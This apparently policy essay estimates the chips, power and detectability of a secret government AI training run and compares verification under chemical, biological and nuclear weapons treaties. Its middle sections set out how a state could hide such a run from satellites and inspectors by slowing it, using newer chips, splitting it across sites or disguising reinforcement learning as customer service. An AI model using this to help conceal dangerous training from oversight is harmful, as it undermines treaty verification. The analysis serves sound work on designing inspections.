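Suppose a defence ministry secretly trains a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves in practice, the run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the ministry needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 40 megawatts and uses about 97 gigawatt-hours over the run.

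A satellite should be able to spot a site that size unless the ministry disguises it. But the ministry could put the chips in a known data centre. The National Security Agency's centre in Utah, for example, has a 65-megawatt supply, which is enough for the run. China could see the building from space but couldn't tell whether the computers were training a model or breaking codes.

An inspector inside the site could learn much more. The number of chips sets an upper limit on computation, since even at full theoretical speed 29,000 H100s couldn't exceed about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Electricity use provides a tighter limit. If the site had used only 10 gigawatt-hours, it could have completed at most about a tenth of the run at normal efficiency. A fast power meter might also detect the regular changes in power use that training produces. These measurements wouldn't show whether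 the model was meant for medical research or for war, so the inspector would need to examine the data or the model itself.

The ministry could make the site less conspicuous by taking longer, buying newer chips or dividing the work. The table assumes that a newer chip, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, does the work of 2.5 H100s and uses 1.75 kilowatts in total.

| How the ministry does the run | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
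|---|---|---|
| H100s, one site, 100 days | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| H100s, one site, one year | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| Newer chips, one site, 100 days | 11,600 | 20 MW |
| Newer chips, one site, one year | 3,200 | 5.5 MW |
| H100s, ten sites, 100 days | 2,900 | 4 MW |

If the ministry had newer chips and could take a year, it could stay well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. By the time it finished, companies would have released better models. That delay matters in a race to the frontier, but less if the ministry only wants a particular dangerous ability.

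Dividing the run among ten sites would avoid the delay, but the sites would have to exchange results over connections much slower than those inside a data centre. Training methods that need less communication make this easier, so the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on them. It would also restrict research on better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two thirds a year, in two years the ministry could match today's 10^26-operation model by running about 3,200 H100s on about 4.5 megawatts for 100 days.

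Reinforcement learning weakens the signal in another way. A model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Many of the chips spend their time producing attempts, which is much the same work as answering customers' questions, so probably only the adjustments would look like training on a power meter. The chips producing attempts also need to exchange less data with each other, so the ministry could spread them among ordinary data centres and claim they were serving users.

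### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that states will sometimes accept intrusive checks on their own armed forces. It bans governments from developing, making or keeping chemical weapons, and covers military bases as well as private factories. States have declared 97 production facilities, according to Scher and colleagues, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023.

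The convention also provides for inspections of secret sites through a procedure called managed access. The host may cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and limit which rooms inspectors enter, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. Inspectors at a military data centre could similarly count chips and read meters without seeing the model's parameters or the data.

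Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection, and the convention's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. This is stronger than the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, under which either the United States or China could block an inspection alone. But states had still not used the procedure by the mid-2020s, and a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but the convention's investigators later found that it had used sarin in 2017.

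### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has bound governments since 1975 but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to create it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

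Negotiations to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. A laboratory that makes vaccines can use much of the same equipment to make weapons, so inspectors may find nothing conclusive.

AI has the same dual-use problem. For now, large training runs are easier to find than biological laboratories because they need many chips, but that advantage shrinks as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. The Soviet case is a reason to take whistleblower protection seriously and to be wary of signing a ban without any means of checking compliance.

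### Nuclear weapons and nuclear safety

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA account for all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty and submit only the civilian sites they choose. The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities, but its inspections were not designed to limit the American or Russian arsenal.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's accounting methods carry over to AI fairly well, because chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and possible to count. Its unequal treatment of countries does not, because an AI treaty that inspected every country except the United States and China would exempt the two governments best placed to train a dangerous model.

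The nuclear powers have used separate treaties to limit each other. A 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles let each side watch the gates of a former missile factory for 13 years and weigh or X-ray some of the vehicles that left. Inspectors could do that because a missile has a known size. A stolen or secretly copied AI model fits on a few small drives, so watching the gates would work for chips but not for the models trained on them.

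American nuclear safety rules more closely resemble today's AI laws. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial power plants and stations two inspectors at each, but it doesn't license the government's nuclear weapons sites. The Department of Energy has largely regulated those itself, with poor results at some. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

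In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio couldn't fine the Department of Energy for past pollution at a uranium plant. Within months Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which lets states fine federal sites, including weapons plants, for breaking hazardous waste laws. Congress did this without a treaty or any promise from the Soviet Union's successors. It could apply safety and security duties to federal AI laboratories in the same way, using American inspectors with security clearances, although this would not reassure China.
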